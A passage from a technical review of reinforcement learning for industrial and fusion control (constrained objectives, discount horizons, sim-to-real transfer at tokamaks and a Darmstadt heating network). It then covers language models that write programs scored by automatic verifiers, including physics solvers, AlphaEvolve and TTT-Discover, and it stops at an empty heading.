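Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue against using a penalty with a fixed weight to enforce requirements that are not negotiable. In their single-variable example, the task is to minimise $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ at or below a limit, say 0.5. The right answer is $x = \pi/6$, where $\sin x$ is exactly 0.5. Replacing the limit with a penalty means minimising $\cos x + c\,\sin x$, and no weight $c$ leads to the right answer. If $c$ is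 below 1, the minimum is at $\pi/2$, which breaks the limit. If $c$ is above 1, the minimum is at 0, which respects the limit but gives the worst possible value of $\cos x$.

The alternative is to state the limit separately:

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le \kappa$$

Here $J$ is the expected return of the policy $\pi$, $J_C$ is the expected total of a separate cost, such as minutes above a temperature limit, and $\kappa$ is the amount allowed. A common way to solve this problem uses its *Lagrangian*:

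$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi) - \kappa\bigr), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

Training alternates between improving the policy for the current multiplier $\lambda$ and adjusting $\lambda$, which rises when the cost is over the limit and falls when it is under. The engineer chooses the limit in physical units, and training finds $\lambda$, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a learned price of constraint violation.

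Ramirez and colleagues compared the two approaches on a classification task in which the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%. None of the 20 fixed weights they tried brought that average within a percentage point of 70%. The Lagrangian method did so with 15 of 20 settings for how fast $\lambda$ changes. It reached 84% accuracy, against 74% for the fixed weight that came closest to the target. They concede that a finer search might have found a weight that worked, and that penalties are a reasonable choice for preferences that can be traded off. The task did not involve controlling a system over time.

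In reinforcement learning, the multiplier can oscillate, a problem that *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as broadly recognised. The multiplier keeps rising while the policy breaks the limit, so it may be too high by the time the policy complies. The policy is then overcautious until the multiplier falls, and the cycle can repeat. The basic update works like the integral term of a PID controller, and one remedy is to add the proportional and derivative terms.

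Even a perfect solution to the constrained problem keeps only the *average* cost within the limit. If a reactor may spend an average of one minute per batch above its maximum temperature, ten batches would comply even if one spent ten minutes above it and the other nine spent none. Bloor and colleagues say that process engineering typically needs limits to hold at every step, during training as well as in use. To meet that requirement, engineers need methods that check or restrict individual actions.

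### Effects that arrive late

A policy also has to account for the delayed effects of its actions. In EAST, the coil currents change within milliseconds, but the density takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds to respond to the gas valve. Adishchev and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.99 and one action per millisecond, which gives an effective horizon of roughly 100 milliseconds (one divided by one minus the discount factor). A reward 100 milliseconds away has a weight of 0.37, and one 300 milliseconds away only 0.05. Training therefore gives little weight to the slowest effects of adding gas.

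The policy nevertheless typically kept the density within about 0.15 × 10¹⁹ particles per cubic metre of final targets between 1.5 and 3.0 × 10¹⁹. Those figures are for the final part of the run, when the targets no longer change and density, which responds slowly, is easiest to control.

Changing the discount factor can change which policy is best. In an example from *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one option brings rewards of 0, then 50, then −50. It is worth 12.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, but only about 0.5 with a factor of 0.99, because the later loss almost cancels the gain. A policy with the lower factor may therefore choose this option over a safer one that would be worth more with the higher factor.

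Lee stresses that the discount factor is part of the objective and separate from the time between actions. If the EAST policy acted ten times as often with the same factor, its horizon would shrink to 10 milliseconds. Holme and colleagues avoid this by first choosing the horizon $T_h$ in physical time, then setting the discount factor to $1 - \Delta t/T_h$, where $\Delta t$ is the time between actions. An engine controller that acts every 10 time units with a horizon of 100 has a discount factor of 0.9.

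A longer horizon makes learning harder, because more actions could have caused any given result. This was a particular problem in the detonation engine, where the waves move quickly but the overall pattern changes slowly. Holme and colleagues had the policy observe and act in a frame that moves with the waves, so that the pattern appears almost still. The policy could then act less often, which meant fewer decisions within the same horizon, and training was more reliable. So far this works only in simulation, and Holme and colleagues do not claim that current engines, whose fuel injectors are fixed in place, could produce an injection pattern that follows the waves.

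## Moving a controller from the simulator to the real machine

Most learned controllers for industrial energy systems, like the detonation-engine policies, have run only in simulation, according to *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026). A real plant never responds exactly as its simulator does, and engineers usually cannot list all the differences in advance. They can make the simulator more accurate, train the policy to tolerate the simulator's errors, or continue training the policy on the real plant.

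### From the simulator to the first real run

Degrave and colleagues trained their TCV policies in a simulator that calculates how coil voltages change the currents in the coils, vessel and plasma, and how the plasma moves and changes shape as a result. Each run began from a plasma state taken from a past experiment. A model of the sensors added noise and delay to the policy's sensor readings, and a model of the power supplies added a delay and an offset to its commands.

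After training, the team removed the randomness the policy had used for exploration, so the same readings would always produce the same commands. They compiled the network into code that had to finish within 50 microseconds, half of TCV's control cycle, and checked the timing of every compiled policy. In the experiments, TCV's conventional controller formed the plasma and held it until a preset moment. The policy then took over all 19 control coils without further training, which researchers call *zero-shot* transfer.

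Only the policy has to run on the machine, so the critic can be larger and can use information that isn't available there. At TCV, the critic had about 718,000 parameters, compared with 266,000 for the policy. It also had a memory of earlier readings, which helped it account for delays. Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025), whose DIII-D policies used the smooth-minimum reward described earlier, gave their critic noise-free readings and the exact shape of the simulated plasma. With this extra information, training was about twice as fast and the policy reached a higher reward.

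### What differs on the hardware

Some of the simulator's parameters will be wrong. A plasma's electrical resistance, for example, varies between discharges, and operators cannot measure it directly. If it is higher than the value in the simulator, the coil currents gradually drift away from those the policy was trained on.

The simulator omits other effects entirely. TCV's power supplies can stick at zero output when the current in a coil changes direction and the controller commands too little voltage. Degrave and colleagues penalised coil currents near zero, and the policy learned to raise the voltage whenever it reversed a current. They also used penalties to keep policies out of conditions that the simulator was known to represent poorly.

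Delay is especially dangerous when the system is unstable. One TCV plasma had a vertical instability with a growth rate of 1.4 kHz, so a displacement would grow by about 15% in the 0.1 milliseconds between commands. Xing and colleagues assumed in their simulated tests for EXL-50U that each position reading arrived 1 millisecond late. The controller issued 10,000 commands per second, so it was responding to a position ten commands out of date.

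Sensors are noisy, and some fail or were never installed. Each DIII-D policy uses a fixed set of 69 to 94 magnetic sensors. Its training included noise but no failed sensors, so a failed sensor would give the network a kind of input that was absent from its training. In the Darmstadt heating network, each heat store has three temperature sensors, too few to measure its heat content accurately.

The plant also changes after training. Lademann and colleagues mention new components, revised electricity tariffs, and boilers and generators that lose efficiency. After any of these changes, engineers may have to update the simulator and retrain the policy, often with a new search for training settings. At DIII-D, operators can rewire the coils between discharges, so Subbotin and colleagues trained each policy for one wiring arrangement.

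### Calibration

Calibration means adjusting a simulator's parameters until its output matches measurements. Xing and colleagues ran EXL-50U's existing PID controller in their simulator and compared the results with two real discharges. In one, the simulated plasma swung widely or escaped control, while the real plasma only oscillated. The simulation matched the real discharge much more closely after the team multiplied the simulated position signal by 2.3 and added noise. For the other discharge, they had to use a factor of 2.6.

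Running the simulator with a controller is a demanding test, because an error in the simulated position changes the next command, which changes the position again. However, the team chose the factor separately for each discharge, so the good match does not show that either value would work for the next discharge.

Calibration takes data and a lot of engineering time. Lademann and colleagues add that manufacturers often do not disclose the control logic inside their equipment. A more detailed simulator is also slower. Tracey and colleagues report that their TCV simulator typically took about 2 seconds per step on one processor core, or more than five hours for one second of plasma. They reduced the training time for one task from about 40 hours to 10 by training the policy on three parts of the discharge separately as well as on the whole.

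A team can also fit the entire simulator to data from past experiments, as with the tearing surrogate. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained a policy in such a simulator for the HL-3 tokamak, where it controlled a real plasma for 100 milliseconds.

### Randomising the simulator

When engineers do not know a parameter's true value, they can draw a new value for each training run. This is called *domain randomisation*. The policy $\pi$ then maximises its average return over the whole range:

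$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\,\bigl[J(\pi, \xi)\bigr]$$

Here $\xi$ stands for the uncertain parameters, $p$ is the distribution the engineers draw them from, and $J$ is the expected return with those parameters. At TCV, $\xi$ included the plasma's resistance, its pressure and how strongly the current was concentrated in the centre. Degrave and colleagues kept the values fixed during each run and did not give them to the policy, because no sensor on the real machine would measure them. The policy therefore had to work for all of the values.

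The ranges usually come from past experiments. If they are too narrow, the real plant may fall outside them, but very wide ranges may make the policy less precise, since it has to suit many different plants. Because the objective is an average, training can also produce a policy that performs poorly in a small part of the range in return for better results elsewhere.

Sensor noise is comparatively easy to add to a simulator. Subbotin and colleagues measured how much the real signals fluctuated and added random errors of the same size to the simulated ones. Delay is also easy to add, but it makes the task harder to learn because the latest reading no longer describes the current state.

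These methods can still leave a steady error on the real machine. To reduce it, engineers can add an integral term outside the network, as Xing and colleagues did, or give the policy its own past error as an input. Tracey and colleagues supplied the average error in plasma current since the start of the run. In simulation, this considerably reduced the steady error in the current, but the shape errors rose slightly.

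### Fine-tuning on real data

Fine-tuning continues training on data from the real machine, so it can correct errors that nobody thought to simulate. The AWAKE policy was trained entirely on a live beam line, where trials are quick and do little harm. A DIII-D policy needed about 500,000 interactions of 1 millisecond each, or 500 seconds of plasma. Collecting that much data on the real machine would take about 170 three-second discharges, and an untrained policy would lose many of the plasmas early.

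Fine-tuning a policy that already works should need far less data, but Tracey and colleagues still expect it to be difficult because real discharges are scarce. Records of past experiments are another possible source of data. Degrave and colleagues doubt that TCV's records are varied enough, and there are few or none for plasma shapes that nobody has produced before. None of the TCV, DIII-D and EXL-50U policies discussed here was fine-tuned on its machine.

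### Magnetic control on TCV

Degrave and colleagues trained each policy on 5,000 copies of the simulator, usually for one to three days. In their first demonstration, the policy raised the plasma current, stretched the plasma, moved it by 10 cm, formed an X-point and then returned the plasma to its starting condition. The typical (root-mean-square) error was 0.62 kA in the current and 0.75 cm in the shape. The team had aimed for errors of 5 kA and 2 cm, so the policy clearly met the aim, but the shape measurements are accurate only to about 1 cm and can't reliably distinguish errors that differ by a few millimetres.

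Harder tasks produced larger errors. In a *snowflake* plasma, which has two X-points close together, the policy reduced the distance between them from 34 to 6.6 cm with a typical position error of 3.7 cm. Another policy held two separate plasmas in the vessel for 200 milliseconds. Some quantities settled slightly away from their targets. Degrave and colleagues report results for individual discharges but no overall success rate, and they warn that the policies are not guaranteed to avoid disruptions.

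Tracey and colleagues later measured the sim-to-real gap directly, by running three policies both in simulation and on TCV. The task was to hold the plasma's shape for one second:

| Policy | Shape error in simulation | Shape error on TCV |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier policy | 0.69 cm | 1.21 cm |
| Updated training software | 0.35 cm | 0.70 cm |
| Updated software and stricter reward | 0.18 cm | 0.86 cm |

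The updated software improved both results. The stricter reward then halved the simulated error, but the real error was larger. Tracey and colleagues suggest that the plasma's resistance was close to the edge of the range used in training, and that the policy trained with the stricter reward performed worse under those conditions. The error started low and grew during the discharge, as one would expect from their explanation. But each policy was tested in only one real discharge, so ordinary variation between discharges could also explain the difference.

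They also tested a snowflake policy trained with a stricter reward for the position of the X-points. Its average error was 0.27 cm in simulation and 1.74 cm on the machine, less than half the earlier policy's 3.66 cm, but the plasma began to oscillate vertically and disrupted 0.58 seconds after the policy took over. The 1.74 cm average excludes the most serious error because it covers only the period before control was lost.

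### DIII-D from raw magnetic signals

DIII-D is nearly twice the size of TCV. Its standard control system first reconstructs the plasma's shape from magnetic measurements and then corrects errors with PID controllers. The policies from Subbotin and colleagues skip the reconstruction and convert the raw measurements into commands for 18 coils, 4,000 times a second. Training one policy took less than a day on 512 processor threads, even though the developers told the trade publication NS Energy that their simulator runs more slowly than the real plasma.

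The team tested four policies in two sessions. For the first two, the simulator started each run at a random temperature but included no external heating, so the plasma cooled during the run. One of these policies controlled a real plasma for three seconds, three times the length of its longest training run. It held the plasma's centre in place even after operators switched off a separate, faster controller for vertical position. But the heating was stronger and the total coil current about 15% lower than in the reference discharge, so the plasma expanded towards the wall.

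The other policy from the first session had trained on a plasma with only short bursts of heating at 2 MW. It kept control under continuous heating at 7.5 MW, but with larger errors, which disappeared when operators turned the heating off.

For the second session, the team kept the temperature and density profiles constant during each training run and scaled them by a random factor of up to 4, so training included plasmas that stayed at high pressure. The new policies performed equally well at every pressure tested, and changes in heating no longer visibly moved the plasma's centre. Over 11 discharges, the average shape error was usually below 1.2 cm and the centre usually stayed within 0.7 cm of its target. These figures cover only the last 100 milliseconds of each policy's control, so they exclude any disturbance just after the policy took over.

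*Advanced Magnetic Plasma Control Enabled by Reinforcement Learning*, a later account by Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues, credits the improvement to the new treatment of pressure. This is plausible, because the errors that disappeared were those that had grown with pressure. But the new policies also trained on more varied data, with 2,230 starting states from 14 discharges. The earlier two had 119 states from 5 discharges and 1,898 from 9, respectively.

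The policies typically placed the X-point within 0.4 cm horizontally, but were still off by up to about 4 cm vertically. Subbotin and colleagues attribute the vertical error to the distribution of current near the plasma's edge, which they had not controlled in training. This distribution strongly affects the X-point's height. The developers told NS Energy that they were not yet claiming better performance than the existing system.

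### Vertical position on EXL-50U

The EXL-50U policy has a much narrower task. It controls a single coil from readings of the plasma's vertical position, and its training covered only about 10 seconds of simulated plasma. Xing and colleagues tried it because 95 of 251 recent discharges on the machine had ended in a disruption, and loss of vertical control accounted for 77% of the identified causes.

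In more than ten real discharges, the policy kept the plasma stable for as long as it was in control. The comparison with PID described earlier used seven discharges. In each one, Xing and colleagues measured 100 milliseconds under PID and the next 100 milliseconds under the policy. Comparing adjacent periods keeps the plasma conditions similar, although the PID period always came first.

In one discharge, the policy stayed in control for another 100 milliseconds while the plasma current was falling. The plasma drifted away from its target and oscillated more strongly. Xing and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the changing plasma and the model used for training, and they expect a policy will need a more robust design or updated parameters to handle this phase. The test periods were also too short to show whether the policy would prevent disruptions over a full discharge.

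### The Darmstadt heating network

Lademann and colleagues describe a transfer that worked less well. The heating network at the ETA Research Factory at the Technical University of Darmstadt has a gas boiler, two gas-burning units that produce both heat and electricity, and a heat store. Every three minutes, a learned policy decided which units to run, at which of two settings, and whether to use the store. It was a supervisory controller, and the existing local controllers still operated the pumps and valves.

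The team trained the policy in a detailed simulator calibrated with measurements from the network. Over a two-day check, the simulated totals differed from the measured ones by 6% for electricity and 5% for gas. Both the policy and the factory's rule-based controller then ran for 90 simulated days and three real ones:

| Measure | Rule-based, simulated | Learned, simulated | Rule-based, real | Learned, real |
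|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (ct/kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall from target temperature (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| CO₂ emissions (g/kWh) | 266 | 242 | 280 | 276 |

In simulation, the policy cut costs by 18%. On the real network, its costs were about 4% higher than those of the rule-based controller, and the temperature shortfall was more than three times as large. The policy did run the network stably, and its emissions remained slightly lower.

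Lademann and colleagues offer three reasons why the policy did not take advantage of changing electricity prices. It had no forecasts, its reward may have given too little support to long-term savings, and its discount factor gave too little weight to later rewards. These reasons could explain a mediocre policy, but they do not explain why it did worse on the real network, because they also applied in the simulator, where the policy beat the rules. Lademann and colleagues explain that difference by pointing more generally to the difficulty of relying on a simulator.

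Several calibrated parameters ended up at the limits of their permitted ranges, which suggests that they were compensating for errors in the model or the measurements. Matching total energy over two days is also a weak test of the simulator's temperatures, since periods when it uses too much energy can cancel periods when it uses too little. The policy behaved very differently from the rule-based controller. It constantly switched the store between charging and discharging and never used the second heat-and-power unit. If the calibration data came mainly from rule-based operation, they would have contained little information about how the network responds to the policy's way of operating it.

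The cost comparison is weak evidence. Three days is less than one weekly cycle of demand, and the controllers started from different conditions. A controller that starts with a full heat store can burn less gas, and this advantage matters far more over three days than over 90. The rule-based controller's cost was also 0.5 ct/kWh lower in the real trial than in simulation, which is more than the 0.3 ct/kWh difference between the two controllers on the real network.

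The temperature result is harder to dismiss, because the rule-based controller's shortfall was 1.1 K in both settings while the policy's rose from 0.9 to 3.5 K. Simulating the same three days from the measured starting temperatures would help show how much of the policy's increase came from the simulator. Other researchers may be able to try this, since *Supplementary Material* (Lademann, Clement and colleagues, 2026) provides results from both the simulated and real experiments.

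### Why the tokamak policies may have transferred better

None of these studies compares tokamaks with heating networks, so any explanation of the difference is an inference from a few cases. Most likely, the tokamak policies needed their simulators to be accurate only over short periods. With the discount factors used at TCV and DIII-D, the effective horizon in training was about 10 milliseconds. New readings arrive many times in that period, so the policy can correct small errors before they build up. At Darmstadt, planning around the daily cycle of electricity prices would mean looking 480 decisions ahead, and errors in the simulated heat store would accumulate over that time.

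This explains the disappointing costs better than it explains the low temperatures. The policy received temperature readings every three minutes and could in principle have reacted to them. Its choices were limited, however, because each unit had only two settings and the heat-and-power units had to run for at least three hours once started.

The tokamak teams also had better-established equations. Degrave and colleagues say that the equations used in their kind of simulator hold for magnetic control on all present-day tokamaks. The Darmstadt simulator, by contrast, had to represent many commercial components.

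Randomisation may have helped too. The TCV and DIII-D teams varied the properties of the plasma. Lademann and colleagues describe varying the starting temperatures and the operating data, but not the properties of the equipment. But randomisation cannot be essential for every transfer, because the EXL-50U policy trained on a single reconstructed discharge and still worked for short periods while conditions were steady.

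The heating policy at Darmstadt also faced a stricter test, because it had to outperform a controller that already worked. At TCV and DIII-D, success mainly meant keeping the plasma close to its targets. Of the three tokamak studies, only the one at EXL-50U compared the policy with the existing PID controller in the same discharges, and the policy matched the PID controller's accuracy.

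## Language models that design and discover against automatic checks

The controllers described so far output a voltage or a valve setting. A language model can instead write a program, a circuit or a mathematical construction, which a verifier runs and scores. Developers can use the scores to train the model, guide a search with a fixed model, or do both.

### Training the model on its own attempts

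Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards suits tasks where checking an answer is easier than finding one. *RESYN* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Sudoku puzzle, which can be hard to complete even though a short program can check a filled grid. During training, the model writes several answers to each question, the verifier scores them, and the training algorithm makes the higher-scoring answers more likely and the lower-scoring ones less likely.

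A widely used algorithm, group-relative policy optimisation, compares each answer with the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R) + \epsilon}$$

Here $R_i$ is the score of answer $i$, the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. $A_i$ is the *advantage*, which is positive for answers that score above the group's average. This average replaces the critic in actor-critic methods, so there is no second large network to train.

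Suppose a model writes four programs to solve the same equation. One crashes, and the other three run with errors of 8%, 2.5% and 1.1%. The table gives the advantages under a graded score and under a score that only checks whether the program runs:

| Program | Graded score | Advantage | Runs or not | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 0 | −1.26 | 0 | −1.73 |
| 8% error | 0.2 | −0.63 | 1 | 0.58 |
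| 2.5% error | 0.6 | 0.63 | 1 | 0.58 |
| 1.1% error | 0.8 | 1.26 | 1 | 0.58 |

The graded score moves the model towards the two most accurate programs. The other score reinforces the program with an 8% error as strongly as the one with a 1.1% error. If all four programs ran, every advantage under that score would be zero, so the model would learn nothing from the group.

The algorithm applies a program's advantage to every piece of text in it, so one bad line counts against all the good ones, and averaging this out takes many samples. Most versions also limit how much one update can change the model, and some add a penalty for drifting from the model that training started with.

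### Writing solvers for differential equations

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics* (Cai, Utkarsh and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to partial differential equations, which describe processes such as fluid flow and the spread of heat. A program written to solve such an equation can run without raising an error and still give badly wrong results, for instance because it mishandles the edge of the region.

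The team worked with eight families of equations and an open coding model in three sizes (3, 7 and 14 billion parameters). Most of the original models' programs failed before they produced output that could be scored. Only 17% of those from the 7-billion-parameter model ran and returned output in the right form. The team therefore first trained each model to imitate 2,048 example solvers drawn from 71 standard numerical schemes.

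Reinforcement learning then used 512 problems. The model wrote eight programs for each one, and the team repeated the whole set 50 times, which comes to roughly 200,000 programs. A prompt states the equation and the required format, but not which numerical method to use. The verifier runs each program on hidden cases with varying grids, physical parameters and starting conditions, so a memorised answer would not score well. The reward has three factors:

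$$R = V \cdot R_{\text{traj}} \cdot R_{\text{phys}}$$

The first, $V$, is 1 if the program runs and returns finite numbers in an array of the right shape, and 0 otherwise. The second measures accuracy. If $E$ is the relative error against a hidden reference solution, then

$$R_{\text{traj}} = e^{-E/0.05}$$

This formula produced the graded scores in the table above. Cai and colleagues show that $R_{\text{traj}}$ equals the probability that the program passes a pass-or-fail test whose tolerance is drawn at random from an exponential distribution with a mean of 5%.

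The third factor, $R_{\text{phys}}$, measures consistency with the equation. Putting an approximate solution into the equation leaves a remainder, called the residual. The reference solution is also approximate and has a residual too, so the verifier compares the two. A program whose residual matches the reference's gets a factor of 1, and one whose residual is twice as large gets 0.61. Because the factors multiply, good consistency cannot make up for poor accuracy.

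The team counted a program as successful if its error was at most 1%. On the eight training families, a single program from the trained 7-billion-parameter model succeeded 68% of the time, and at least one of eight succeeded 83% of the time. The 14-billion-parameter model reached 89% and 97%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much larger general-purpose model from 2025, reached 24% and 50%. Its programs ran about as often as those of the 7-billion-parameter model (81% against 80%), so the difference was in accuracy. But Claude was not trained on the 2,048 examples, and it could not run and fix its code, as an engineer would normally allow. The comparison is therefore good evidence for specialised training, but weaker evidence that a small model can replace a large one in practice.

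To test the reward, the team trained the 7-billion model once with $V$ alone and once with $V \cdot R_{\text{traj}}$. Adding the accuracy factor raised the success rate of a single program from 58% to 71%, and that of the best of eight from 76% to 84%. The typical error fell by 38%. Neither run included the consistency factor, $R_{\text{phys}}$, so these gains don't measure its effect. The model trained with all three factors did slightly worse (68% and 83%) than the one trained with two, so there is no sign that checking the residual helped on familiar equations.

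### Results on unseen equations

Cai and colleagues also tested the models on ten equations that were absent from training. The table compares each model after imitation alone with the same model after reinforcement learning:

| Model size | One program, imitation only | One program, after RL | Best of eight, imitation only | Best of eight, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 3% | 7% | 15% | 20% |
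| 7 billion | 4% | 11% | 28% | 57% |
| 14 billion | 14% | 21% | 60% | 50% |

The 7-billion-parameter model improved most. It learned to solve an equation that combines transport, diffusion and growth, apparently by adapting a scheme from one training family and adding the missing terms. Yet it almost always failed on equations with only transport and diffusion. If it has learned to combine numerical methods, it does not do so reliably.

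The consistency factor may have helped here. The 7-billion-parameter model's best-of-eight rate on these equations was 57% with the full reward and 33% without the consistency factor. But there were only ten equations, so the results on two or three of them could account for the difference.

The largest model's best-of-eight rate fell from 60% to 50%, and its typical error grew about elevenfold. Its single-program rate rose, but almost entirely because success on the Gray–Scott equations went from 25% to 100%. These equations describe two chemicals that react and diffuse, much like one of the training families. Reinforcement learning may have made the model favour fewer methods, which helps when the first program has to work but is a disadvantage when any one of eight will do.

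RESYN gives broader evidence of transfer. He and colleagues had a language model write 418 puzzle environments, each with a generator and a verifier, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 16,000 of their puzzles. The training data contained no ordinary maths problems, but the model's score rose from 82% to 91% on a test of school maths and from 10% to 14% on a harder competition test. For the same total number of puzzles, training on more kinds of puzzle, and so more verifiers, gave better results.

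### Evolving programs with a fixed model

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the steps of Google DeepMind's search in detail. An engineer supplies a complete program, which may be crude, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores the result. The system then repeats the following steps:

1. It picks a parent program from a database, along with a few others as inspiration.
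2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt.
3. A Gemini model proposes edits, each consisting of a block of existing code and its replacement.
4. The system applies the edits, runs the new program and stores it with its score.

A search that always builds on the best program so far could get stuck on a single idea. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes two remedies. The database can keep several populations that evolve separately, or it can keep good programs of different kinds, such as short and long ones. A weaker program with an unusual approach may then be chosen as the starting point for new programs.

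Scoring a program can take much longer than writing it, so AlphaEvolve can try each program on small, easy tests first and drop the weak ones. It needs thousands of samples from a language model and can change hundreds of lines of code, whereas the older FunSearch needed millions of samples to evolve functions of 10 to 20 lines. Novikov and colleagues say that with so few candidates, it is feasible to spend around 100 hours of computing time scoring each one.

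In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), AlphaEvolve mostly evolved programs that search for mathematical objects, so the evolved program was not itself the final answer. Each call to the language model takes a lot of computation, but the search program it produces can examine a vast number of candidates with little. Novikov and colleagues report that, on more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time.

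### Schedules, circuits and numerical methods

The best-documented engineering result is a scheduling rule for Google's data centres. According to *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Google DeepMind's announcement of the system, the rule had been in use for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. The figure comes from live operation, and the rule is short, readable code that engineers can inspect and debug. AlphaEvolve also made an important piece of Gemini's matrix-multiplication code 23% faster, according to the same announcement. Speeding up this one component shortened Gemini's training by only 1%.

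AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for Google's AI chips (TPUs). The change had to pass checks that the circuit still computed the same function before engineers accepted it. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update from the following May, reports that one of the system's circuit designs is now in the silicon of the next generation of TPUs. Neither announcement gives the area or power saved.

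Other results in the update need some care to interpret. On a standard problem in running electricity grids, AlphaEvolve improved a neural network so that it found feasible solutions over 88% of the time, up from 14%. A feasible solution respects the grid's limits but isn't necessarily the cheapest, and the figure does not describe a grid in operation. For simulations of molecules on Google's quantum processor, AlphaEvolve proposed circuits with a tenth of the error of conventionally optimised ones. According to the update, a logistics company's routes also became 10.4% more efficient, saving over 15,000 kilometres a year. Google Cloud made AlphaEvolve generally available in July 2026, according to a note added to a post by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025).

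AlphaEvolve's contribution is clearer in a result from numerical optimisation. The number of operations needed to multiply two $n \times n$ matrices grows roughly as $n^\omega$, and mathematicians have spent decades lowering the best upper bound on $\omega$. Recent bounds come from solving a large optimisation problem, in which any solution that satisfies the constraints proves a bound. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026) first reformulated the problem so that they could solve a version with about 7 million adjustable parameters instead of 25,000. Their own optimiser lowered the bound by about 0.000097. AlphaEvolve then refined the optimiser, which brought the total reduction to 0.000162 and the bound to 2.371177.

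AlphaEvolve therefore contributed about 40% of the improvement, and it started from a method that people had designed. The result matters more to theory than to practice, because even for matrices with a million rows, lowering the exponent this much reduces $n^\omega$ by only about 0.2%.

### How well the search works

Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026), in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, tested how much the design of the search matters. Using the same budget of generated text, they compared 12 simple evolutionary set-ups with an even simpler method, which repeatedly asks the model to improve the same starting solution without showing it the results. On each of five tasks, several evolutionary set-ups beat repeated asking but others did not, and the best set-up varied with the task and the language model. Repeated asking usually did better when the task was to pack circles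 into a square.

The evolutionary searches produced increasingly similar candidates as they went on. Three established systems, including open-source relatives of AlphaEvolve, generally kept more variety but often scored no better than the simple set-ups. The quality of the early candidates did predict success. Sakarvadia and colleagues therefore spent the first part of the budget on independent attempts and started the evolution from the best of them. This improved the established systems by 2–21% without increasing the total budget. These results are a good reason to ask how well plain repeated sampling would have done on the same budget whenever an evolutionary system sets a record.

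*AgentDiscover* (2026) lets a language-model agent direct the whole search, while the verifier still does the scoring. In AlphaEvolve, by contrast, a human-written program chooses the parents and the language model only proposes edits. AgentDiscover regularly clears the agent's working context, which helps the agent find new ideas and saves it from processing an ever-longer history.

### Training during the search

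Yuksekgonul and colleagues, whose bound for Erdős's overlap problem appeared earlier, combine the two mechanisms in a system called TTT-Discover. Each round starts from eight earlier solutions and generates 64 new attempts from each. The system uses the scores to choose which solutions to build on next, as AlphaEvolve does, and also to update the model. After 50 rounds, it keeps only the best solution it has found.

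Group-relative training is a poor fit for this purpose because it rewards anything above average. Yuksekgonul and colleagues replace the advantage with one that strongly favours the top of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{e^{\beta R_i}}{\text{mean}(e^{\beta R})} - 1$$

They also penalise drift from the original model. With the four graded scores used earlier (0, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8) and $\beta$ set to 10 for illustration, the advantages are −1.00, −0.99, −0.52 and 2.51. The program that scored 0.6 is above average, but training now discourages it. The real system adjusts $\beta$ automatically, because a high value makes early training unstable and a low one gives too little credit to small improvements later.

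The clearest test was a competition to write fast code for an operation used in AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures. All times are in microseconds:

| Method | A100 chip | H100 chip |
|---|---|---|
| Best human entry | 4,531 | 1,371 |
| 25,600 attempts without training | 9,220 | 5,390 |
| TTT-Discover, 25,600 attempts | 2,198 | 1,161 |

Without training, the model's best of 25,600 attempts was slower than the fifth-best human entry on both the H100 and the A100, but with training it beat every human entry. Training measured speed only on the H100, so the gain on the A100 shows that the code was not merely tuned to one chip. But on a second competition task, TTT-Discover did not beat the best human entry by a statistically significant margin. On Erdős's problem, untrained sampling reached 0.380906, already better than AlphaEvolve's 0.380924, so less of the result there is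 due to training.

Other systems from 2026 train only a small part. *Evolving in Thought Space* trains a small model to guide a larger, frozen one, because when one model does everything, a low score could mean either a bad idea or a good idea badly coded. Training only the model that chooses ideas focuses the learning on those choices and avoids having to update the larger model. *HarnessTTT* (2026) also freezes the main model, but trains a second one to redesign the software around it.

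Training may not be necessary. In *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept the model fixed and gave it two sets of written notes. One contains practical lessons about what makes programs fail, and the other the ideas behind changes that raised the score. The same model updates the notes during the search. For half of the new attempts, the model also receives a specific instruction, usually to apply an idea from the notes to the current program.

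On all five mathematical tasks, the notes, used with the search procedures of TTT-Discover and ThetaEvolve, gave better results than training. They also needed 83–85% less computation and about half the running time. On Erdős's problem, the bound was 0.380862 with the notes, 0.380876 with training and 0.380945 with neither.

The large saving in computation is credible, because updating a model requires so much of it. The evidence that notes lead to better solutions is weaker, because the margins are small and Liu and colleagues took the training results from the original papers instead of running the training again. The results also depend partly on luck when a search reports only its best solution. Still, it is fair to question what training adds in mathematics, since a fixed model without notes did at least as well as the trained one in two of the nine comparisons.

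### Scores from laboratory measurements

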